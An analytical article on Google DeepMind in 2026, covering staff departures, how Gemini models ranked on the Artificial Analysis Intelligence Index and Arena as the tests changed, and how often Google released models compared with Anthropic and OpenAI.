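By Zeki's count, 13 of the 29 AlphaFold2 authors, or 45%, had left DeepMind. A month earlier, the Financial Times had reported that nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors of the original AlphaFold papers had left the company entirely, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Exame's *Google DeepMind desfaz equipe premiada com Nobel para reforçar aposta em IA* (2026) says the newspaper based its figure on career moves and on people who knew about them.

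The two counts probably differ because of how they treat transfers to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Alphabet spun out of DeepMind in 2021. The Financial Times appears to have counted the authors who transferred there separately from those who left, whereas Zeki asked only who was no longer at DeepMind. A quarter of 29 is about seven, so half a dozen transfers would explain the gap. The Financial Times also looked at more than one research paper and included only full-time employees, so the two groups of authors may not match exactly.

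SignalFire puts yearly attrition among engineers at large technology companies at about 9%. At that rate, 11 of the 29 authors would have left in the five years since the paper came out in 2021, compared with the 13 who did. SignalFire found in 2025 that about 52% of engineers across the industry stayed at a company for four years, while 55% of the AlphaFold2 authors were still at DeepMind after five. The comparison favors DeepMind a little, because many of the authors had already worked there for some time, and established employees are usually less likely to leave than new recruits.

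So the number of departures was only slightly higher than one would expect, but who left is more worrying for Google. A DeepMind employee told the Financial Times that Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, the three who left for Anthropic, were all core members of the company.

### "Exodus" and "fair share"

The Decoder called the departures an "exodus" in June, and by August The Week's *Google* (2026) had called them "an exodus of AI talent" in its headline.

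"Exodus" is the wrong word for the workforce as a whole. DeepMind was still hiring about two people for each one who left, a healthy ratio for an ordinary employer. Carta's *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025* puts the ratio at about 1.4 for start-ups in medical devices, health technology and business software. In August 2025, Semafor called Meta "Best in Show" among big technology companies because two engineers had joined it for each one who left. A year later, about the same ratio at DeepMind was treated as evidence of decline. "Exodus" better describes what happened among Gemini's technical leaders, but they are a small, senior group, and Zeki's count largely leaves them out.

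Keeping pace with the industry is one reasonable test of Hassabis's claim that Google wins its "fair share" of top talent, and DeepMind has done so since 2022. Its research and engineering staff grew by 27% a year, compared with 23% for hiring across the sector.

By the summer of 2026 that was probably no longer true. At a hiring-to-departure ratio of 2 to 1, a lab's growth rate equals its departure rate, because it hires one person to replace each leaver and one more. Growth of 23% a year would therefore imply that DeepMind was losing 23% of its researchers every year, about twice the rate that SignalFire's retention figures suggest. If the departure rate is nearer 12%, the lab is growing by about 12% a year, roughly half as fast as the sector had been.

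## Where Google's models ranked

Kahn's second claim was that Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro often ranked outside the top five on AI leaderboards. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the Intelligence Index on 7 June 2026, just over two weeks before the column appeared. By the day of the column, it had probably fallen to seventh or lower. The model had not changed, but two strong competitors had arrived and Artificial Analysis had changed the tests.

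### How the Intelligence Index works

The index is a weighted average of test results, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

index = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

Here *s* is the model's score on a test and *w* is that test's share of the index. If a test counts for 20%, a model that scores ten points higher on it gains two points on the index.

On most tests, the score is the percentage of tasks the model gets right at the first attempt. Some tasks, such as writing a business report, have no single right answer, so AI judges compare two models' work. Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which players gain points by beating others. The firm uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as judges to limit any bias towards a judge's own family of models.

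Artificial Analysis then converts the rating to a score. For AA-Briefcase, a test built around office projects that last several weeks, it subtracts 500 from a model's rating and divides the result by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 becomes a score of 0.5.

Artificial Analysis also replaces a test with a harder one when all the leading models pass nearly everything on it, because the test no longer separates them. When the firm launched version 4.0 in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google*. The firm issued eight more versions, some of them minor, between June and November 2026. A score therefore means little without its version number, because comparing scores from two versions can make a model look as if it has suddenly become worse.

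Most models also have several effort settings, which control how long they reason before answering, and Artificial Analysis tests many of them separately. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that, in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 23 points more at its highest setting than at its lowest, while its cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. A ranking can list every setting, only each model's best setting, or only each lab's best model, and Google's rank depends on which of these the ranking uses.

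### Votes instead of tests

Arena has no fixed questions and no answer key, only its users' votes. The ratings that come out of them have a direct meaning. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the chess formula gives the share of votes it should win, leaving ties aside:

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the March 2026 Arena ratings of the companies' best models as 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. Google was third, nine points behind Anthropic. With a gap that small, users should prefer Anthropic's model only about 51% of the time.

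Voters reward qualities that a benchmark doesn't measure, including an answer's style. In June 2025 an update to Gemini 2.5 Pro raised its rating by 24 points, to 1,470, and extended its lead on the leaderboard. Google's Tulsee Doshi said the company had improved the model's "style and structure" after complaints about an earlier version, according to *New Gemini 2.5 Pro model achieves top-tier science and coding performance* (Buntz, 2025). Some of the votes may have been for clearer formatting, which helps someone reading the answer but doesn't help much when a model has to fix a program overnight, unsupervised.

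A third well-known ranking, the Epoch Capabilities Index, puts models from different years on one scale. Its publisher, the research group Epoch AI, also gives an error range for most scores, which many rankings omit. Gemini 1.5 Pro, from September 2024, scores 132.7, with a range of 128.5 to 133.8. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, scores 128.8, with a range of 124.2 to 130.7. The scores are almost four points apart, but the ranges overlap. The Intelligence Index uses a different scale, but the width of these ranges is a reason to be cautious about reports of a one-point lead there.

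### First place in November and February

Gemini 3 Pro entered the Intelligence Index in first place in November 2025, three points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever* called this lead the largest in a long time, though its author thinks benchmark scores are mostly noise. The model came first on five of the ten tests then in the index.

By January, GPT-5.2 led, with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro close behind. Google retook the lead in February, when Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 on version 4.0 of the index, against 53 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 51 for GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first on six of the ten tests and cost less than half as much to run as its rivals, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Gemini Takes the Lead* that the model also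 set records on difficult tests of expert knowledge, including GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam.

But Gemini 3.1 Pro was seriously weak on one of the ten tests behind that average, GDPval-AA, which gives models professional office work that takes many steps and ends in a finished document. Artificial Analysis put its rating on this test at 1,314 in May, compared with 1,674 for GPT-5.4. If the formula for chess ratings holds here, judges would have preferred GPT-5.4's work to Gemini's almost nine times out of ten. Artificial Analysis said Gemini models had long been relatively weak at agentic tasks.

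Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released that month, did much better at them, with a rating of 1,656. But it scored 55 on the index overall, lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 57.

### Early June: third, fourth or fifth

At the start of June, a reader could have ranked Google third, fourth or fifth using nearly the same data. LMLearning's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a Chinese copy of the ranking from 31 May, lists each model's settings separately, while MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), current as of 7 June, lists results by model.

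| What one counts | Ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google's place |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 (twice), Claude Opus 4.7 | Fifth |
| Models | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | Fourth |
| Labs | Anthropic, OpenAI | Third |

Gemini 3.5 Flash was seventh among models and eighth among settings.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was roughly tied with three other models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 57.2, GPT-5.4 56.8 and Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max 56.6, so only 0.7 points separated third place from sixth. The top two models, Claude Opus 4.8 at 61.4 and GPT-5.5 at 60.2, were more clearly ahead.

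On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which moved every Google model down a place. It scored 64.9, about five points more than any model from another lab, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more performance*.

### 16 June: the tests change

A week later, on 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 4.1 of the index, which gave more weight to agentic tasks. The "Agents" category rose from 25% to 34% of the total, while general knowledge and reading fell from 25% to 18%. Coding and science each lost one percentage point.

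The firm also replaced or upgraded three tests. A new version of GDPval-AA allowed 250 steps, up from 100. Terminal-Bench 2.1, a harder set of command-line tasks, replaced an older set, and a simulated banking service replaced a simulated telephone company. Together these three tests made up half of the new index. Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, because leading models had become too good at it.

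Nearly every score fell, but some fell much further than others:

| Model | Lab | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Points lost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 64.9 | 60 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 61.4 | 56 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 60.2 | 55 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 57.2 | 46 | 11 |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | 54.7 | 44 | 11 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi | 53.8 | 42 | 12 |
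| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 51.5 | 44 | 8 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about twice as many points as the models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its drop was closer to that of the Chinese models, which were also good at answering hard questions but less good at long tasks.

The new category weights probably explain less than half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11-point drop. If a model scored 50 points lower on the agent tests than on everything else, moving nine percentage points of weight to those tests would lower its overall score by 0.09 × 50, or 4.5 points. The rest of the drop probably came from the change to harder tests, where Gemini fell behind after keeping up a respectable average on the old ones, and from any changes in how much each test counted within its category.

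There is no sign that Artificial Analysis made these changes with Google in mind. Companies were starting to give models whole jobs, so testing them on whole jobs had become more useful than asking more exam questions. In that sense, the new score was a better guide to what Google's rivals were selling, and the old one had probably made Gemini look better than it was.

### Was Fortune right about the top five?

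Google's best score on version 4.1 was between 46 and 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46. Gemini 3.5 Flash must have scored 50 or less, because Artificial Analysis later noted that until June only Anthropic and OpenAI had produced a model scoring 51 or more. Flash may well have scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, since it was much better at agentic work.

In mid-June, Z.ai, which Kahn calls Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2, which scored 51. That put at least four models ahead of Google's best: Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were probably ahead too. If they lost about five points each, as their successors did, both would have scored around 52, and Google's best model would have ranked seventh.

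Kahn's description, "outside the top five", was probably right for both models on the index as of 23 June, but would have been wrong for Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks earlier. If these estimates are correct, Google fell three places in that time, two because new models, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.2, ranked above it, and one because version 4.1's change of tests moved GPT-5.4 ahead. Version 4.1 had a larger effect on Google's gap to the top models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been about four points behind Claude Opus 4.8 and was now ten behind.

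Google was probably fourth among labs, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai. The ranking by lab is relevant because Kahn was asking whether Google was dropping out of the leading group of companies. The best model from a fourth-place lab may well rank seventh, since rival labs often have several models on the list.

Kahn was also right that Google had fallen behind Zhipu, but the index doesn't show Google behind MiniMax. MiniMax's M3 scored about two points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro on both versions of the index, and on version 4.0 it also scored lower than Gemini 3.5 Flash. Kahn referred to "various" leaderboards without naming them, so M3 may have beaten Gemini on another one.

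Google ranked a little better on Arena, at least relative to OpenAI, one of the two companies that Kahn thought had overtaken it. In the 7 July ranking, two weeks after the column, Google was seventh for text, again outside the top five, and OpenAI was tenth, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. Claude Fable 5 was first for text, code and agentic tasks.

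### A leader nobody could use

Customers could not use the model at the top of the index for much of June. The Commerce Department imposed the export controls that Kahn mentioned on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, and Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

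Artificial Analysis kept Fable 5 on its list with a note that it was unavailable, and named Claude Opus 4.8 the most intelligent available model. Someone choosing a model that week could ignore Fable 5, which would move Google's best model from seventh to about sixth. But Fable 5 should count when judging what a lab can build, because it was finished and Artificial Analysis had already tested it.

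Some of the answers it tested for Fable 5 also came from Claude Opus 4.8, which responds when one of Fable 5's safety filters flags a request. The Decoder reports that this happened in about 8% of the tests. Opus 4.8 ranked second on the list, so the substitution is unlikely to have changed the order.

### Six labs above 50, and Google not among them

In the month after Kahn's column, Google's position got worse. Between 8 and 16 July, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI all released strong models. By 17 July, six labs had a model above 50, as Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported:

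| Lab | Best model | Score on version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 57 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.5 | 54 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 51 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 |

Google now ranked seventh at best. Moonshot's rank is more surprising, because its previous model, Kimi K2.6, had scored 43 in June. One release moved the company from behind Google to third in the world. A lab's rank can change that quickly in either direction, so one bad month is weak evidence of a long decline.

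Artificial Analysis tested Google's next model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, in the same month. In August, the firm's chief executive, Micah Hill-Smith, told Nolan that the model was the strongest Google had shipped but was behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and "one or two" leading Chinese labs. That makes Google sixth or seventh. He also said Google's models were significantly behind on tests of coding agents, programs that use a model to change software on their own.

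On 6 August, Artificial Analysis changed the AI models that grade some of its tests and updated its banking test, which raised scores slightly. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in July and 53 by mid-August, when Willison compared it with Qwen 3.8 27B, a much smaller Chinese model that scored 52. Changes this small can still move a model past 50 without any improvement to the model itself.

Gemini 3.8 Flash came out on 2 September and entered the index in tenth place. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had just passed all of Google's models, and Meta's chief AI officer, Wang, wrote "gemini who?" on X, according to *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026).

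On 4 September, a day after Shao's article, Artificial Analysis published version 4.2 and ranked Google seventh among the leading labs, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.ai. The seventh-place and tenth-place rankings both describe the same week.

These rankings all compare Google's smaller models with other labs' best, because Google had not yet released its next Pro model. That is a fair way to rank labs, since customers can only use released models, but it is less fair to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which did very well for its size. On DeepSWE, which tests whether a model can turn a short request into a working change to existing software, Flash passed about 74% of runs, the same as Claude Opus 5. It cost an average of $2.36 per task, compared with $11.84 for Opus.

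### Version 5 and the return to first place

Artificial Analysis launched version 5.0 in late October. It removed four tests, including GDPval-AA and Humanity's Last Exam, and added three. It went back to four categories of equal weight, now called knowledge work, coding, science and general.

In FrontierCode 2.0, the biggest new coding test, models must make 132 changes to real open-source projects. Earlier coding tests mostly checked whether a program ran, but this one also checks whether the project's maintainers would accept the change. A model that fails any essential check gets no marks for that task.

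In the other important change, Artificial Analysis raised the share of the index that relies on hidden questions or answers to 60% in version 5.0, after raising it from 20% to 40% in September. When a test's questions and answers are public, a lab can train its models on them, deliberately or by accident. The change hurt open-weight models, which anyone can download and which mostly come from China. The best of them trailed the leader by three points under the previous version and by 12 under version 5.0.

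Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first a day later, scoring 59, one point more than Claude Opus 5.5 and two more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), it came first on four of the nine tests. Its best result was on AA-Omniscience, which rewards correct facts and penalises made-up ones. Carbon scored 54 on the test's scale of −100 to 100, well ahead of its rivals. But Claude Opus 5.5 was better at programming when each model ran inside its own lab's coding tool. SpaceXAI, Meta and Moonshot, which all ranked below Google overall, were ahead of it on knowledge work.

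At the beginning of September, when Google was still in seventh place, Artificial Analysis said it had been working on version 5 for months. That makes the timing less suspicious than it may look, although *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, an article in the Czech business newspaper Hospodářské noviny, observed that the new method suited expensive American models. The hidden tests also make the result more convincing than Google's lead in February, since it is harder to prepare a model for unpublished questions.

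The one-point margin is less convincing. If Carbon led Opus 5.5 by five points on one test and trailed it by five on another, moving a tenth of the total weight from the first test to the second would erase the one-point lead. Someone who cared slightly more about office work than about factual accuracy could reasonably have put Carbon second or third.

Few people could use Carbon, either, because Google first gave it only to selected organisations that defend against cyberattacks, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*. Excluding a leading model that was not widely available would have helped Google in June, but in October it would have moved Claude Opus 5.5 into first place ahead of Google. Google's best widely available model in October was Gemini 4 Argon, released earlier that month. Carbon scored nine points more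 than Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), so Argon had about 50, level with Meta's best model and eight points behind Anthropic's.

Google's lead lasted about two weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 65. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place on 17 November. The next day Google introduced Gemini 4 Neon, which came third with 61.

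Although Neon ranked third, below Carbon, it is probably better evidence of a recovery because developers and paying subscribers could use it from the first day. Google also reports in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* that the model placed second on Arena's new index of agentic tasks and on the Vals Index, and first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. Companies choose which results to announce, but the coding result is striking because Hill-Smith had called coding agents a clear weakness only three months earlier.

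### What the ranks leave out

Speed was Google's most consistent advantage while it was behind. In June, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.6 minutes per task on the index, compared with 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and 6.4 for Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.5 Flash could generate more than 280 tokens a second, faster than any other model with a similar score. Speed matters a great deal to users waiting for an answer, though hardly at all if they leave an agent working overnight.

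The index also tests mainly text in English. Gemini models accepted text, images, video and speech, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 accepted only text and images. In May, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 84% on MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images, which was the highest score Artificial Analysis had recorded. Gemini 3.1 Pro was second with 82%. Neither result counted towards the index, so a company that wanted a model to process recordings or diagrams might have picked Google that month even though its rank was slipping.

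Google's models were sometimes cheaper than Anthropic's, but they had no general price advantage. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a bargain in February, but running the whole index on Gemini 3.5 Flash cost 75% more. Flash had a lower price per token, but it took more steps and processed much more input text. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about 40% more per task than the previous version, at the same token prices. By October, Carbon cost several dollars less per task than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but about six times as much as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

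Hill-Smith told Nolan that Google could do very well without being at the frontier, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend so heavily on their models that winning there is "pretty existential" for them. Google designs its own AI chips, which makes it less dependent on other companies for computing power, and it rents out computing power through its cloud business. It also owns products with billions of users, so it can put a new model in front of those people without persuading anyone to switch. Kahn had made a similar argument about distribution in June.

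Google's own figures partly support this view. Its services for developers were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute in the second quarter of 2026, up nearly 40% from 16 billion in the first. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost first place during the same period. Some of the increase probably came from models using more tokens for the same job, so the number of customers or tasks will have grown more slowly. Google also said it was short of computing capacity, which suggests that weak demand was not its main problem.

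Distribution should protect Google best in products such as its search engine, where people use whatever model Google gives them. It protects Google much less where customers can choose a different model for each job, as many programmers do, and this is where Gemini was weakest in the summer of 2026.

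## How often Google and its rivals released models

Whether Google was slow to release models in 2026 depends on which models one counts. It went 223 days without announcing a new flagship, nearly twice the four-month wait that Kahn had criticised in June. In that time it released six smaller models, the last of them 20 days after the one before.

### The release calendar

Most of the dates below come from the labs' release notes. These include Google's notes for its Gemini API, which lets other companies' software use its models, as well as Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). For Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the table uses the day each model became available on Google Cloud, which also sells Claude. Anthropic may have launched them slightly earlier.

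The table covers only general-purpose models. It leaves out Google's open-weight Gemma models, the "Instant" models that OpenAI tunes for chatting, and models built for speech, images, video, robotics, coding or cybersecurity. Flagships are in bold. Limited releases were only for selected customers. Models without a label went straight to general release.

| Month | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
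| Nov 2025 | **18: Gemini 3 Pro** (preview) | **24: Opus 4.5** | |
| Dec | 17: Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | | **11: GPT-5.2** |
| Jan 2026 | | | |
| Feb | **19: Gemini 3.1 Pro** (preview) | **5: Opus 4.6**; 17: Sonnet 4.6 | |
| Mar | 3: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (preview) | | **5: GPT-5.4**; 17: GPT-5.4 mini and nano |
| Apr | | **Early April: Mythos Preview** (limited); **16: Opus 4.7** | **24: GPT-5.5** |
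| May | 7: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (general); 19: Gemini 3.5 Flash | **28: Opus 4.8** | |
| Jun | | **9: Fable 5**; 30: Sonnet 5 | **26: GPT-5.6 Sol**, with Terra and Luna (limited) |
| Jul | 21: Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | 24: Opus 5 | **9: GPT-5.6 Sol**, with Terra and Luna (general) |
| Aug | 13: Gemini 3.7 Flash | | |
| Sep | 2: Gemini 3.8 Flash; **30: Gemini 4 Argon** (announced) | **1: Fable 5.1**; 22: Opus 5.5; 28: Sonnet 5.5 | **3: GPT-6 Astra** (limited); **4: GPT-6 Astra** (general) |
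| Oct | **13: Gemini 4 Argon** (general); **28: Gemini 4 Carbon** (limited) | 7: Haiku 5.5 | 26: GPT-6.1 Terra |
| Nov | **10: Gemini 4 Carbon** (general); 12: Gemini 4 Hydrogen; **18: Gemini 4 Neon** | **9: Fable 5.2** | **17: GPT-6.2 Astra**; 17: GPT-6.2 Sol |

The table omits three smaller OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, because their exact dates are unclear. OpenAI announced the first two after Astra, and then GPT-6.1 Sol. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* places GPT-6.1 Sol at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, a few weeks after Astra. The table also omits the Mythos versions that Anthropic launched alongside each Fable model.

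Some of the labels are debatable. Opus counts as a flagship only until June, when Fable 5 arrived. Google stopped using the names Pro and Flash with Gemini 4, which makes its flagships harder to identify. Neon costs less than Carbon but scored slightly higher on the Intelligence Index, so both count as flagships. Hydrogen is much cheaper, and Google published advice on moving from Gemini 3.8 Flash to it, so it counts as a smaller model.

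### Checking Kahn's comparison

Kahn's dates are accurate. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February, so a June release of Gemini 3.5 Pro would have come 102 to 131 days later, and "about four months" is a fair description. In that time Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, the two updates Kahn counted. He was right to leave out Opus 4.6, which came out two weeks before Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The Mythos class also arrived within those months, although the date depends on what counts as a release. Mythos Preview came out in early April with strictly limited distribution, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. The public did not get access until Fable 5 came out in June, and had it for only three days before the export controls. Kahn's comparison would hold without Mythos, because Google had released no new flagship while Anthropic had updated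 Opus twice.

Including OpenAI would have strengthened Kahn's case. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 two weeks after Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.5 seven weeks later. When the column appeared on 23 June, Google's newest flagship was 124 days old, OpenAI's was 60 and Anthropic's was 14.

The weak point in the comparison is that Gemini 3.1 Pro was only a preview, which Google can withdraw quickly. Google shut down the previous one, Gemini 3 Pro, on 9 March, 111 days after launch, with 11 days' notice. Google Cloud still listed Gemini 3.1 Pro as a preview on 16 November, almost nine months after its release.

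A company that waited for stable versions therefore got no new Google flagship model from the start of the table until Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026.

### The longest wait under four rules

The choice of rule makes a large difference. This table shows the longest gap, in days, between releases from 18 November 2025 to early December 2026. It excludes limited releases because most customers couldn't use them.

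| What counts as a release | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagships, including previews | 236 | 84 | 84 |
| Flagships, stable versions only | at least 329 | 84 | 84 |
| Models of any size, including previews | 77 | 73 | 84 |
| Models of any size, stable versions only | at least 170 | 73 | 84 |

Google's 236-day wait runs from Gemini 3.1 Pro in February to the general release of Argon. Counting to Argon's announcement on 30 September gives the 223 days mentioned above. Google's previous wait for a flagship, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, was only 93 days, close to the longest waits at the other two labs.

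With smaller models included, Google's longest wait between releases was 77 days and OpenAI's was 84. OpenAI's wait fell between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the count leaves out two specialised coding models it released in that time. Including them would reduce OpenAI's longest wait to 76 days. The differences in that row are too small to call any lab slow.

Over the whole period, Google released 13 general-purpose models to the public, Anthropic 13 and OpenAI 15. Five of Google's were flagships, compared with seven of Anthropic's and six of OpenAI's. Up to the day of Kahn's column, Google had released two flagships, OpenAI three and Anthropic five.

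The first rule is the most useful for Kahn's question, because a lab's place in the leading group depends on its best model, and a series of cheaper models doesn't necessarily keep it there. Counting previews that anyone can use also makes sense, since they show what the lab can build. Kahn was right by that rule, and Google's wait soon grew much longer than the one in the column.

A developer choosing a model for everyday work might reasonably prefer the third rule, because the difference between flagships and smaller models had become less clear. On 1 December Google began sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its last stable Pro model, to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Google evidently considered a new Flash model good enough to replace an old Pro one. Its rivals' cheaper models were also getting closer to their flagships in performance.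 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on one coding test, at about a fifth of the cost.

### Four Flash models in 106 days

Google released its smaller models at shorter and shorter intervals. Gemini 3.6 Flash came out 63 days after 3.5 Flash, 3.7 followed 23 days later, and 3.8 came 20 days after that. These were all stable releases, not previews. Shao cites a Wall Street Journal report that Flash models take less computing power to modify than Pro models, so several research teams could try different approaches at once.

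Google released four new versions in 106 days, but in practice it was repeatedly replacing one product, so customers did not have four new models to choose between. On 8 October it withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash from the menu in its developer tool and redirected requests for them to newer versions. Gemini 3.7 Flash had lasted 56 days.

OpenAI does something similar without changing the number. Developers can use a model called "chat-latest", which follows whatever model ChatGPT is using. OpenAI released a version of it on 5 May and replaced it on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August. None of these four versions, released over 93 days, appears in the calendar above. They may have been smaller changes than Google's, but it's impossible to tell from the names.

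Google itself improved Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 without changing its name. If it had done the same with Flash in 2026, its release count would have been three lower for the same work.

### What happened to Gemini 3.5 Pro

In May, Pichai said at I/O, Google's annual developer conference, that Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June. Even a release on June 30 would have come 131 days after Gemini 3.1 Pro, a longer gap than any between flagship releases at Anthropic or OpenAI, so Kahn's criticism didn't depend on Google missing the date.

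Google did not release the current generation's flagship model in June and was still testing it in July. That month, Alphabet also discussed Gemini 4 publicly for the first time, on its second-quarter earnings call. Lundy reports in *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* that Gemini 4 was already in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data.

On 3 September, Google's website still described Gemini 3.5 Pro as "coming soon". Shao, citing the Journal, reported that Google had discarded internal candidates that weren't enough of an improvement on Flash. Later that month, Kavukcuoglu said Gemini 4 was close to release, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. Google announced Argon on 30 September and made it generally available 13 days later.

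Gemini 3.5 Pro seems never to have come out. Google's API notes have no entry for it up to 13 October, and Releasebot's copy of the notes has none from then until 3 December. Argon effectively took its place 105 days after the end of June, a delay longer than the 93 days between Google's previous two flagships.

### Four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks

Google announced four Gemini 4 models in 49 days, starting with Argon and followed by Carbon on 28 October, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November. That was at least as many models as either Anthropic or OpenAI released in the same weeks. Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, two GPT-6.2 models and perhaps GPT-6.1 Sol.

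Google now looks even faster under the stricter rule, which had earlier made it look so slow. Its first three stable flagships in the period, Argon, Carbon and Neon, became available within 36 days. In November, Artificial Analysis wrote that Google "continues to accelerate its release cadence".

Reports of the gap between Argon and Carbon also vary because some mix announcement dates with general release dates, as Kahn did. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* puts the gap at two weeks, which is correct from Argon's general release to Carbon's announcement. The two announcements were four weeks apart, and so were the two general releases.

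On 1 December Google said it would send all requests for Argon to Carbon from 15 December, nine weeks after Argon's general release. The two models cost the same per token. Carbon was a considerable improvement, so it should count as a release, but it was more of a replacement for Argon than an addition to the range.

凤凰网's *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026), a Chinese report on Google's recent launches, warns that it is too early to credit the run to the change of leadership in August. The order of events supports that caution, since Gemini 4 was in pre-training by July, before Kavukcuoglu took over the daily running of the lab. The new arrangement may have helped Google finish the models and get them to customers, but it can't explain why Google started training them.

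### What release dates can't show

A model may be working long before its release date. Anthropic's best public model that spring was Opus 4.7, but selected customers had a stronger Mythos model about two months before the public got Fable 5. Google may also have had strong unreleased models in the summer, though the discarded candidates suggest that it had no better Pro model ready to release.

Many leading models are now also released in stages. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and gave it first to business customers in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. Other business customers and subscribers to the expensive Pro plans got it a day later, and people paying $20 a month got it within hours of that, according to 9to5Mac's *GPT-6*. These gaps are so short that it hardly matters which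 date is counted as the release. But the general release came 13 days after the limited one for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon, and about two months after it for the Mythos class.

Governments can also affect release dates. In the newsletter that carried the June column, Kahn reported that OpenAI was working closely on Daybreak with several US government offices, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. Anthropic was meanwhile negotiating with the White House over how to judge the severity of attempts to get around a model's safeguards, as a condition for getting Fable and Mythos back. Outsiders can't tell from a release date alone whether a lab was waiting for officials or its model wasn't good enough, though the reported problem with Gemini 3.5 Pro was the model itself.

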